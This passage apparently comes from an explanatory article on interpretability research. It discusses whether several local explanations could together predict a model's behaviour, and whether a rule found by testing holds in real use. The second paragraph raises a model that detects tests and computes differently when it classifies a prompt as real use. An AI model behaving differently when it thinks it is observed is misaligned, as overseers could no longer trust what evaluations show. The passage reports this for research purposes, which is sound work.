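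A mathematician who commented on Gao's post asked whether small sets of inputs, each with its own explanation, could cover all the relevant data even if no single explanation did. Nothing rules this out, and together these explanations could predict a model's behaviour well, which would satisfy the DeepMind team. They would be less useful for Gao's purposes, because the boundaries between the sets may change in the next model. They could also hide mistakes like the wrong variable in Li and colleagues' logic task, which Li and colleagues noticed only by comparing the groups.

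The rule for the range also has to hold in real use. Researchers find it by testing prompts, but a model that can detect tests may compute differently when it classifies a prompt as real use. To check for this, researchers would need test prompts that the model can't distinguish from real use. Nanda and colleagues consider these very difficult to make, partly because models can detect text written by another language model.
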